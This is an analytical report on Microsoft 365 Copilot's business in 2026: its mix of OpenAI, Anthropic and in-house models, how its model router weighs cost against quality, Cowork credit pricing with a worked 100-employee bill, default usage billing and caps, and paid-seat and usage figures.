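Copilot depended entirely on OpenAI in the summer of 2025, when Charles Lamanna asked Nadella to pay for Anthropic's models. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna said later. Judson Althoff, the head of the commercial business, objected to the price. Customers paid a fixed amount for each Copilot seat, so every request sent to Claude would add a cost but no revenue, and Microsoft already had a model that could answer for no extra fee.

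凤凰网 reports that Lamanna also remembered an objection on principle, that a company should stick to its convictions. This was the weaker argument, because GPT had since lost the lead that made the original bet on OpenAI sensible.

In Lamanna's demonstrations, Claude beat OpenAI's models at Excel arithmetic and slide design, the tasks customers were complaining about. Arithmetic is easy to judge, while slide design is partly a matter of taste, although overlapping text is a clear flaw. Neither account gives scores, but Lamanna only had to show that relying on one supplier made Copilot worse at some of the tasks people had bought it for.

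He also warned that "model monogamy" was a risk regardless of which model was ahead, because software built around a single model comes to rely on how that model behaves. Engineers learn which wording makes it lay out a table properly, for example, and write code to handle its usual mistakes. Some of that work stops being useful when they replace the model, so the longer Microsoft waited, the harder it would be to switch.

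### Which model does which job

Microsoft brought Claude into Office in September 2025 and has since added models quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol arrived around 23 September 2026, according to Quickenden's *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (2026). Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) covered the next pair ten days later. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra for Copilot on 20 November, three days after the company released them to developers on its Foundry service. Andreou had said he wanted leading model quality without being late to market, and by that measure Copilot is doing much better than in early 2025.

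| Models | Developer | Where Copilot uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Chat, Office apps, Cowork, Code |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Chat, Cowork, Copilot Studio, Word, Excel, PowerPoint |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Cowork and Copilot Studio; also Chat and the Office apps for early-access customers |
| MAI models | Microsoft | Common Excel tasks, PowerPoint images, GitHub Copilot |

Copilot sometimes uses models from two companies on the same task. In Researcher, its tool for writing long reports, a feature called Critique uses Claude to check the output of OpenAI's model.

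Customers also have to consider which company runs each model, because that company handles their data. Copilot's OpenAI models used to run only on Microsoft's Azure servers. In July 2026, starting with GPT-5.6, Microsoft began offering some models that OpenAI runs itself as a subprocessor (an outside company that processes customers' data on Microsoft's behalf). Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* gave quicker access to new models as one reason. Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* explains that data stayed inside Microsoft's services under the older arrangement, and that administrators can keep it there by turning off the models OpenAI runs.

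Claude raised the same problem in Europe, where Microsoft left it off by default. Lamanna (2026) promised in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that, by the end of 2026, Claude would process European customers' data within the EU and its close trading partners. From 9 December, Microsoft will turn Claude on for everyone at British and European organisations that have not chosen a setting, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026). Britain is outside the EU boundary, and Claude will process British data in the United States, according to press reports. A London law firm that has never looked at the setting could therefore start sending clients' documents abroad.

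### How the model router chooses

A model router is software that decides which AI model handles each request. Lamanna's teams built Copilot's router around a language model of their own. It picks the cheapest model that can do the job without a loss of quality, and most Office users leave it on, in "auto" mode. Parekh describes the router's purpose more than its workings, but a router of this kind would probably go through these steps:

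1. Copilot collects the request and whatever goes with it, such as the open spreadsheet.
2. The router rules out models that the administrator has turned off or that the app doesn't offer.
3. A small model estimates what kind of task this is and how difficult it will be.
4. The router picks the cheapest remaining model that is likely to do it well.
5. That model does the work, and Copilot returns the result.

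Asking Copilot in Word to shorten a paragraph and make it more polite might use 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that AI companies charge for, including the answer. GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models available, has a list price of $10 to $75 per million tokens, according to StorageReview's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra Hits GA in Microsoft Foundry*. At that price, the request would cost between 1 and 7.5 cents. A small model would cost less, and the user would probably never notice the difference. If 30 million people each made ten such requests a day, saving one cent per request would save $3 million a day.

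Now suppose a finance manager asks Cowork to combine the accounts of three subsidiaries, in different currencies, into a five-year forecast. The agent has to read dozens of files, write formulas, check the results and correct its work when they don't match. It could easily use 500,000 tokens, which would cost between $5 and $37.50 at Astra's list price. The router should still choose a model of that class, because a mistake in the first year's figures would carry into the other four. These are the prices developers pay on Azure, not Microsoft's own costs, but they show how much two requests from the same office can differ in cost.

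If the router sends the polite paragraph to Astra, Microsoft wastes a few cents. Sending the forecast to a small model is a worse mistake, because the customer gets a bad forecast and may not find out for months. Some hard requests also look easy. "Check this total" is three words long, but the error may be in a hidden column. When the customer pays a fixed price, Microsoft saves money by using the cheaper model more often, so it needs good measurements of quality to avoid overusing it.

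One way to reduce such mistakes is to have the router report how confident it is in each decision, so that software can pass doubtful cases to a stronger model. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) describes Decision-1.1, a small model that Microsoft sells to developers for this purpose. It sorts requests and gives each decision a calibrated confidence score, so about nine in ten decisions scored at 90% should be right. Copilot's own router may work differently.

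### What the Anthropic bill comes to

Parekh says Copilot has more than 30 million business users, which is most likely a count of paid seats. Dividing $2 billion by 30 million gives about $67 a seat each year, less than a fifth of the $360 a business pays at the list price of $30 a month. That figure makes Althoff's worry look exaggerated.

But the average is misleading. The number of seats more than doubled during 2026, so for most of the year Microsoft had far fewer than 30 million. If it started with 15 million and grew steadily, the average cost per seat would be closer to $90. Use is also very uneven. Many people with a seat hardly open Copilot, and many European companies have had Claude turned off. If a tenth of the seats accounted for nearly all the use of Claude, each of those would cost Microsoft about $670 a year, well above what the licence brings in. This is one reason to charge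 for Cowork by usage.

The $67 also leaves out everything Microsoft spends on running the other models. Parekh writes that Microsoft can run OpenAI's models for free, which can only mean that it pays no extra fee for them. It still has to buy the chips and electricity, and a chip handling a Copilot request can't serve a paying Azure customer at the same time. It is unclear whether the free terms cover the newer models that OpenAI runs itself. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last into the 2030s, so the advantage should continue for some years. Herrera reported in June that a new agreement had given both companies more freedom to compete with each other.

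After OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's in 2026, Lamanna moved some of the work in Office back to OpenAI's models because of the difference in price. According to 凤凰网, this and the router noticeably improved Copilot's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running it. Lamanna had originally argued for Claude partly because it was better at the time, so the move is consistent with his earlier reasoning.

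Microsoft has also cut planned spending on Claude for its own employees. It had intended to spend $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology for them, separately from Copilot, but reduced that by a third, according to Kanchwala in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*.

### Microsoft's own models

Reducing costs was an explicit purpose of Suleyman's new job. Nadella and Suleyman both said in their March memos that Microsoft's own models should advance the state of the art and make its products cheaper to run. Microsoft was not free to build large models until it renegotiated its contract with OpenAI in 2025.

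Suleyman's division presented seven models at the Build conference in June 2026. The most ambitious was MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* says the team trained it without distillation, the practice of teaching one model with another's answers. Professional raters made 1,350 blind comparisons and preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft unveils seven in house AI models at Build 2026* (2026). However, Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, and the company's Opus 4.8 was topping the leaderboards at the time.

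The smaller models have mattered more to Copilot. In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, Suleyman (2026) described how his team further trained MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small model for programmers, on Excel. It then performed about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks. It can also run on older chips, which leaves the newest ones free for other work. An image model cut chip costs for pictures in PowerPoint by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's equivalent.

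OneDrive users saved 26% more of their edited pictures after Microsoft switched to its own model. This is better evidence of quality than a benchmark score because it measures what users did with the results. The "up to 84%" figure is harder to interpret because it gives only the best case. More generally, Suleyman puts the saving at 50% to 90% "in many cases".

These are all narrow jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, based on Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft used its own models where they were cheaper or where a customer's data had to stay in a particular place. In late September, Quickenden still listed Microsoft's models as "coming soon" among the models people could choose.

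Microsoft released seven more models at Ignite on 17 November. One of them, MAI Code 2, is 98% as good at coding as GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the cost, and 96% as good as Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the cost, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). The 40% figure relies on a discounted price, according to *코파일럿 MAI Code 2* (송, 2026). On the day Microsoft made the comparison, it also began selling GPT-6.2 Sol, the successor to GPT-6.1 Sol. Suleyman's team is close behind the leaders at coding, but the leaders release a new version every few weeks.

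Open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each request, could lower costs further. In June, Herrera reported, crediting Axios, that Microsoft was exploring whether to host models like DeepSeek, from China. That could mean only offering DeepSeek to developers on Azure, but Microsoft also has a way to put an open model inside Copilot, because its *Copilot subprocessor overview* already lists Fireworks AI, a service for running them. If it ran DeepSeek on its own servers, customers' data would not have to go to the Chinese company. Some banks and government departments would probably refuse a Chinese model anyway, and Microsoft would have to let them exclude it from the router.

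### Are cheaper models good enough?

Andreou told Herrera that less powerful, more efficient models can adequately perform a growing share of everyday tasks. The Excel model and Microsoft's security software both support this claim well. In the security software, a small model is meant to handle up to 90% of the tasks and a large one the rest. That combination came first on a leading security benchmark in July, at half the cost of Anthropic's Mythos.

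Lamanna's experience with agent mode is harder to reconcile with it. Agent mode reasons for longer, which uses more computing power, but Microsoft's own measure of customer satisfaction rose clearly after he made it the default. So people noticed the difference even on ordinary work. A cheap model that reasons for longer might give them the same improvement, but the extra computing would add to its cost.

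Small differences in quality also matter more when an agent works through many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 82% of these tasks, while one that is right 97% of the time will complete about 54%. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller. Still, a model that is fine for a single question may be a poor choice for Cowork or Autopilot, which Microsoft wants people to use more.

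Andreou is probably right that most everyday requests don't need the best model, but those that do can account for most of the cost. If 90 out of 100 requests cost one cent each and the other ten cost $5 each, the ten hard requests make up about 98% of the bill. As customers give Copilot longer jobs, Microsoft's spending will depend mainly on requests that need the best model.

### Buying from competitors

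Both of Copilot's main suppliers sell assistants that compete with it. OpenAI has ChatGPT, and Anthropic has Claude Cowork and features that let people use Claude inside Word and Excel. Either company could raise its prices or keep its best model for its own customers for a few months. Anthropic could do so more easily, because Microsoft has no publicly known long-term right to its technology like the one it has to OpenAI's.

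Microsoft has some protection from the risks of relying on outside models. Suleyman wrote that every model in a product "should be substitutable", since any of them could disappear after a security incident or a political dispute. In Microsoft's tests of its Copilot harness, changing the model mattered less than changing the software around it, which suggests that substitution is realistic for many tasks. The suppliers also need Microsoft. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, and Microsoft competes with Amazon for Anthropic's business.

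In July, Microsoft trained its salespeople to put Copilot and its own models ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Microsoft trains sales staff to steer customers away from OpenAI, Anthropic* (Sunil, 2026). That message is awkward because the choice of GPT and Claude is part of Copilot's appeal. Andreou gave Herrera a better argument for buying these models through Microsoft. If an outside model trained on a company's emails and meetings, he said, it would "start to become special in the ways that your company is differentiated". Lamanna promises that nobody uses Copilot customers' data to train such models. But OpenAI and Anthropic can make similar promises to businesses, so this may not be much of an advantage.

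Anthropic doesn't seem to be displacing Copilot within the Office apps so far. The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported in November that use of Claude's own features in those apps was stalling, according to Microsoft's internal data. The report came shortly after Anthropic's latest business products had alarmed Microsoft's investors. Microsoft can see what happens inside its own apps, but probably much less of what people do in Claude's separate app, where an employee might write a whole report before opening Word to print it. Anthropic can also still earn money from customers it loses to Microsoft, because it is paid when they use Claude through Copilot.

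## What does Copilot cost, and how many customers pay for it?

Businesses pay Microsoft $21 or $30 a month for each employee with a Copilot licence, and pay again when those employees hand work to an agent. Microsoft had sold 30 million licences by its July 2026 results, twice as many as in January but still less than 7% of the Microsoft 365 seats businesses pay for. It did not update the number in October.

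### What the licence covers

The standard licence costs $30 a month on top of a Microsoft 365 subscription. Firms with up to 300 users can buy Copilot Business for $21, and SAMexpert lists the same main features for both. Microsoft also sells Copilot Business in three bundles with Office, which have had list prices of $28, $35 and $43 since 1 July 2026.

For this fixed fee, an employee gets Copilot Chat, Copilot inside Word, Excel and the other Office apps, and ready-made agents such as Researcher. Cowork, Code and Autopilot cost extra. The licence includes no Cowork tasks, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026), although nobody can use Cowork without a licence.

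At Ignite in November, Andreou called Copilot "the only way to draft a PowerPoint presentation without spinning a meter", according to Quickenden (2026) in *AI Economics*. "The only way" is an exaggeration, but the remark describes the new pricing fairly well. The licence covers help with a document, but usually not work that Copilot does by itself.

The fixed fee also has usage limits, which Microsoft says it sets so that the vast majority of people never reach one. A licensed user who reaches the limit for a particular model can continue in Auto mode or pay for further use, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026). Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026) reports that the most expensive models, such as GPT-6 Astra, are billed by usage regardless of these limits.

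### What an agent's work costs

Microsoft measures agent work in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. The price of a task depends on the AI model, the search for company data, the tools the agent uses and how long it runs. Short and long tasks can therefore differ greatly in price, and the employee doesn't know the exact cost in advance.

Microsoft sorts Cowork tasks into three sizes. A light task uses a few sources and produces one result at most, a medium task combines several sources into two or more results, and a heavy task searches widely and produces many. HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork* (2026) gives typical prices of $1 to $3 for a light task, $4 to $7 for a medium task and $7 or more for a heavy task. Microsoft's planning estimates in June assumed that tasks ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a different model would change the price.

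Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* estimates that a small, simple program costs $2.50 to $4.50 to build. Hosting it for a small team then costs up to 50 cents a month, while hosting one used across a large company can cost $30 to $50 a month. Office Watch complained in September that Microsoft had published no typical price for a day of Autopilot. Customers probably need that figure most, because Autopilot can keep working when nobody is watching.

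At Ignite, Judson Althoff gave an example of heavy use. In about two hours, he used Copilot to research an event, prepare a keynote speech and its slides, build a customer tracker and a 3D display, and set up an Autopilot to continue the work. This cost about 10,000 credits, or $100. Quickenden thought it might be a bargain, since Althoff did it on a Sunday without calling in his team, but also asked whether a company should count the time people spend watching the AI work, which would raise the cost.

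Comparing this with a competitor's price is difficult. In June, Microsoft tested Copilot Cowork against Anthropic's Claude Cowork, with the same model in both, and found its own product 30% to 40% cheaper per prompt. But Microsoft used only 12 different prompts and priced Claude Cowork at the rates Anthropic charges developers, so a company with a Claude subscription might pay a very different amount. Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, points out that customers can't convert a credit into a price per token, which makes it hard to check whether they are getting a good deal.

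### A monthly bill for 100 people

Suppose a firm buys Copilot Business for all 100 employees. In the light-use case, 20 employees each give Cowork ten light tasks a month. In the heavy-use case, 60 employees each give it 20 light, ten medium and five heavy tasks a month. The table uses the middle of HubSite 365's price range for light and medium tasks and an assumed $10 for each heavy task.

| | Light use | Heavy use |
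|---|---|---|
| 100 licences at $21 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Employees who use Cowork | 20 | 60 |
| Light tasks at $2, per employee | $20 | $40 |
| Medium tasks at $5.50, per employee | none | $55 |
| Heavy tasks at $10, per employee | none | $50 |
| All Cowork tasks | $400 | $8,700 |
| **Total for the month** | **$2,500** | **$10,800** |

Cowork costs about a fifth as much as the licences with light use, and more than four times as much with heavy use. A company on the $30 licence would pay $900 more in both cases, and the firm also has to pay for Microsoft 365 itself.

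Buying credits in advance would save only a little. Microsoft's discount starts at 5% for 300,000 credits and reaches 20% only at 300 million, far more than a firm of this size could use. Unused credits expire after a year.

The heavy bill may still be worth paying. Each of those 60 employees hands over 35 tasks for $145, or about $4 a task. If an employee costs the firm $50 an hour, a task pays for itself if it saves about five minutes and nobody has to redo it. But a manager can find it harder to get approval for a bill that might be $2,500 or $10,800 than for a higher bill that stays the same every month.

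### Spending caps and the delayed switch

For Copilot Business, Microsoft sets a default cap of 4,000 credits per user per month, or $40. In the heavy example, the cap would limit each of the 60 employees to $40 of credits and reduce the month's bill from $10,800 to $4,500. They would also get much less work out of Cowork, because someone using it at a steady rate would reach the cap on about the eighth day.

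This is close to what the New Jersey reseller Chris Regan saw among clients' employees, though it is unclear how large their quotas were. Millward reported that most of Regan's customers stayed within what their licences covered.

The default cap allows a fair amount of work. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026) repeats Microsoft's example of what 4,000 credits buy. Each month, they would cover a weekly customer meeting, inbox clear-out and sales pipeline review, plus two replies to requests for proposals and one pitch deck, or about 15 tasks at an average of $2.67 each. The furniture maker in the earlier example could therefore draft its bid for the university's desks and still have credits left.

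Administrators can set their own caps for the whole company, a group or one person, and ask for a warning before people reach them. Users who run out can request more in the app. *Copilot Spending Policies* (Heil, 2026) reports that the highest cap applies if someone belongs to several groups. Adding an employee to a pilot group with a high cap could therefore unintentionally raise that person's limit.

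Microsoft had planned to turn on usage-based billing by default on 2 November 2026 for new Copilot Business licences bought through resellers. It first moved the date to 1 December and then, in early November, to between January and March 2027. The company said it was responding to feedback, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*. The delays did not apply to firms that buy directly from Microsoft, which have had the default since 19 October, according to Heil.

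When one of these firms buys a licence, Microsoft automatically creates an account to charge and a policy that allows the spending. Heil notes that a firm with 100 users could be charged $4,000 a month "that nobody explicitly approved". Firms pay only for what their employees use, so many will pay much less. When Cowork went on general sale in June, the agent was off until an administrator turned it on, which Microsoft presented as a safeguard. Under the new default, a small firm no longer has to decide whether it wants to pay for agents before it can be charged for them.

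Microsoft's explanation is that resellers will spend less time setting up billing and more time helping customers use the product. That is reasonable, but resellers also had good reason to ask for a delay. Heil writes that a reseller is financially responsible for its customers' usage charges, so if a client refused to pay an unexpected bill, the reseller could have to pay it.

It is also unclear how easily a firm can opt out. Microsoft told resellers they could turn off usage billing by setting the cap to zero, but Heil cites an administrator who found that the system rejected zero and required at least 2,000 credits per user. If other customers have the same problem, a 100-person firm might have to accept a possible charge of $2,000 a month or leave its employees out of the spending policy.

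### How many seats Microsoft has sold

Microsoft first revealed the number of paid Copilot seats on 28 January 2026. The figure left out consumer subscriptions and people who use the free Copilot Chat at work, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). The later figures come from *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

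| Results published | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million Microsoft 365 seats |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | 30 million | 6.7% |
| October 2026 | No new figure | Unknown |

In June, Herrera's profile of Andreou put the share at about 4.5%. That comes to 20.25 million seats, which agrees with the April figure. Microsoft 365 had grown to 470 million paid seats by October, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026), so 30 million Copilot seats would be about 6.4% of the total.

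The increase between April and July was twice as large as the one before it. Without an October figure, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether sales have continued at that rate. Microsoft would probably want to tell investors if it had just sold another ten million seats, so growth may well have slowed. But it didn't publish the number before January, and it could also have omitted the October figure because it wants investors to focus more on usage.

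At the list price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3% of Microsoft's sales, which came to $92.3 billion in the latest quarter alone. Actual licence income is lower because many customers pay less than the list price.

### What else could have raised sales

Some of the new seats came from very large customers. Nadella announced in June that the National Health Service in England had rolled out Copilot to more than 500,000 staff. If all those seats were new that quarter, the NHS would account for about 5% of the ten million. The accounting and consulting firm PwC had passed 200,000 seats by October 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q1 FY 2026*.

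*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats rose more than eightfold in the year to September. Microsoft didn't say how many there were, but just 20 such customers would have more than a million seats between them. Contracts of this size usually take many months to negotiate, so talks on some of the deals completed in the spring must have begun before Andreou's promotion in March.

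Microsoft also began selling Copilot in a larger package, Microsoft 365 E7, with the E5 version of Office, extra security software and the Agent 365 console. IntuitionLabs gives its launch date as 1 May 2026, early in the quarter when Copilot gained ten million seats. The package costs $99 a month, compared with $117 for its parts bought separately. The parts other than Copilot would cost $87, so a company that already wanted them could add Copilot for $12 more.

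By October, E7 had millions of paid seats. Microsoft presumably counts these as Copilot seats, since each one includes a Copilot licence. E7 could therefore explain much of the increase, although some buyers must have had Copilot already. It also makes the total harder to interpret, because a company might buy E7 mainly for its security software.

Small firms received even larger discounts. From December 2025 to March 2026, Microsoft cut the price of Business Standard with Copilot from $33.50 to $22, according to the distributor Ingram Micro. Business Standard alone cost $12.50, so Copilot added $9.50 instead of $21. Microsoft still discounted the bundle after March. Its *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* offers the bundle for $23.50, a third below the new list price of $35.

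Restrictions on the free version may have pushed some customers to pay. Microsoft reportedly withdrew free Copilot Chat from the Office apps for some customers in April 2026. If it did, that would fit with the rise in sales that followed, but the evidence for the withdrawal is weak. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) compares the free and paid versions in some detail but doesn't mention the withdrawal.

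Millward reports that in November Microsoft began limiting how much people without a licence could use Copilot Chat, first at smaller organisations and then at those with more than 2,000 seats. Someone who reaches the limit may see an invitation to upgrade, and Microsoft describes these people as "strong candidates" for a paid licence. Administrators can neither see nor change the limits. The limits came too late to affect the July figure, but they could well increase the next one.

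A better product may also have contributed. Microsoft added Claude to Office and made agent mode the default during the same period, and large customers were unlikely to buy 50,000 seats of something their own trials had shown to be useless. But Microsoft improved Copilot, discounted it and bundled it at about the same time, so the number of seats can't show how much each change contributed.

### How much people use it

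Usage should be a better test of the product than sales. In October, Microsoft said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year. If the share of licensed employees using Copilot each day had stayed the same, the quarterly increase would have required about 45 million seats by the end of September. Copilot probably didn't have that many, so employees with a licence seem to be using it more often.

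This calls for caution because Microsoft gave only growth rates, and a fivefold rise from a low number can still leave most seats unused. Microsoft also merged its business and consumer apps during the same quarter, and it is unclear whether the figure covers only people with a paid licence.

PwC is one of the few customers whose use per seat can be calculated. Its employees had 30 million interactions with Copilot in six months, according to Futurum Group. That is 150 for each of its 200,000 seats, or a little more than one per working day. The average was higher if PwC added many of its seats late in the period. Even so, one interaction a day is modest use for a $30 product, and some employees must have used it far less than that.

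Microsoft also reported that the number of customers paying for credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September. But it only began charging for Cowork on 16 June, and companies that had tried the preview paid nothing until July, so hardly any customers could have had a Cowork bill in the quarter used for comparison. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects office customers to accept usage pricing more slowly than programmers did.

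Evidence from outside Microsoft is scarce and mostly old. Citi's estimate of unused seats dates from February, and Recon Analytics finished its survey in January. More recently, Chris Miller of the Missouri reseller ATB Technologies told Millward that 80% of a client's users could be wasting their licences. Miller was arguing that some of them should pay by use instead, which is advice his company sells, so the figure is more a sales argument than a measurement. But it does suggest that resellers still meet customers with many idle seats.

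### What investors think

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Herrera in June that the general perception of Copilot was that "it stinks". He also said that Microsoft had the best distribution in software and technology.

At that point, Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 10% in a year, partly because of Copilot. Investors also worried about the cost of data centres, Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, and the possibility that AI would damage the software business in general. Some fund managers were selling Microsoft shares to make room for newer companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX.

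Microsoft's share price is a poor guide to how investors rate Copilot. The shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading on 28 October, when Microsoft published its latest results, but investors were mainly reacting to Azure's 48% growth and had no new figure for Copilot seats. Microsoft also earns money when Copilot's competitors do well. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power by May 2033.

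Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports that revenue from business customers' Microsoft 365 subscriptions grew by 17%, while Herrera reports that the number of seats grew by only 5%. Average revenue per seat therefore rose by about 11%. Copilot and E7 probably account for some of this increase, but Microsoft also raised the prices of several Microsoft 365 plans in July.

Nadella asked investors for patience on the October call, describing the business market for AI as "a decadelong thing". He may be right, since large organisations change their software slowly. But shareholders are already paying for the expansion, with Microsoft's capital spending at $45.2 billion in that quarter. That is about four times what 30 million Copilot seats would bring in over a year at the list price, although much of the new computing capacity will serve Azure customers instead.
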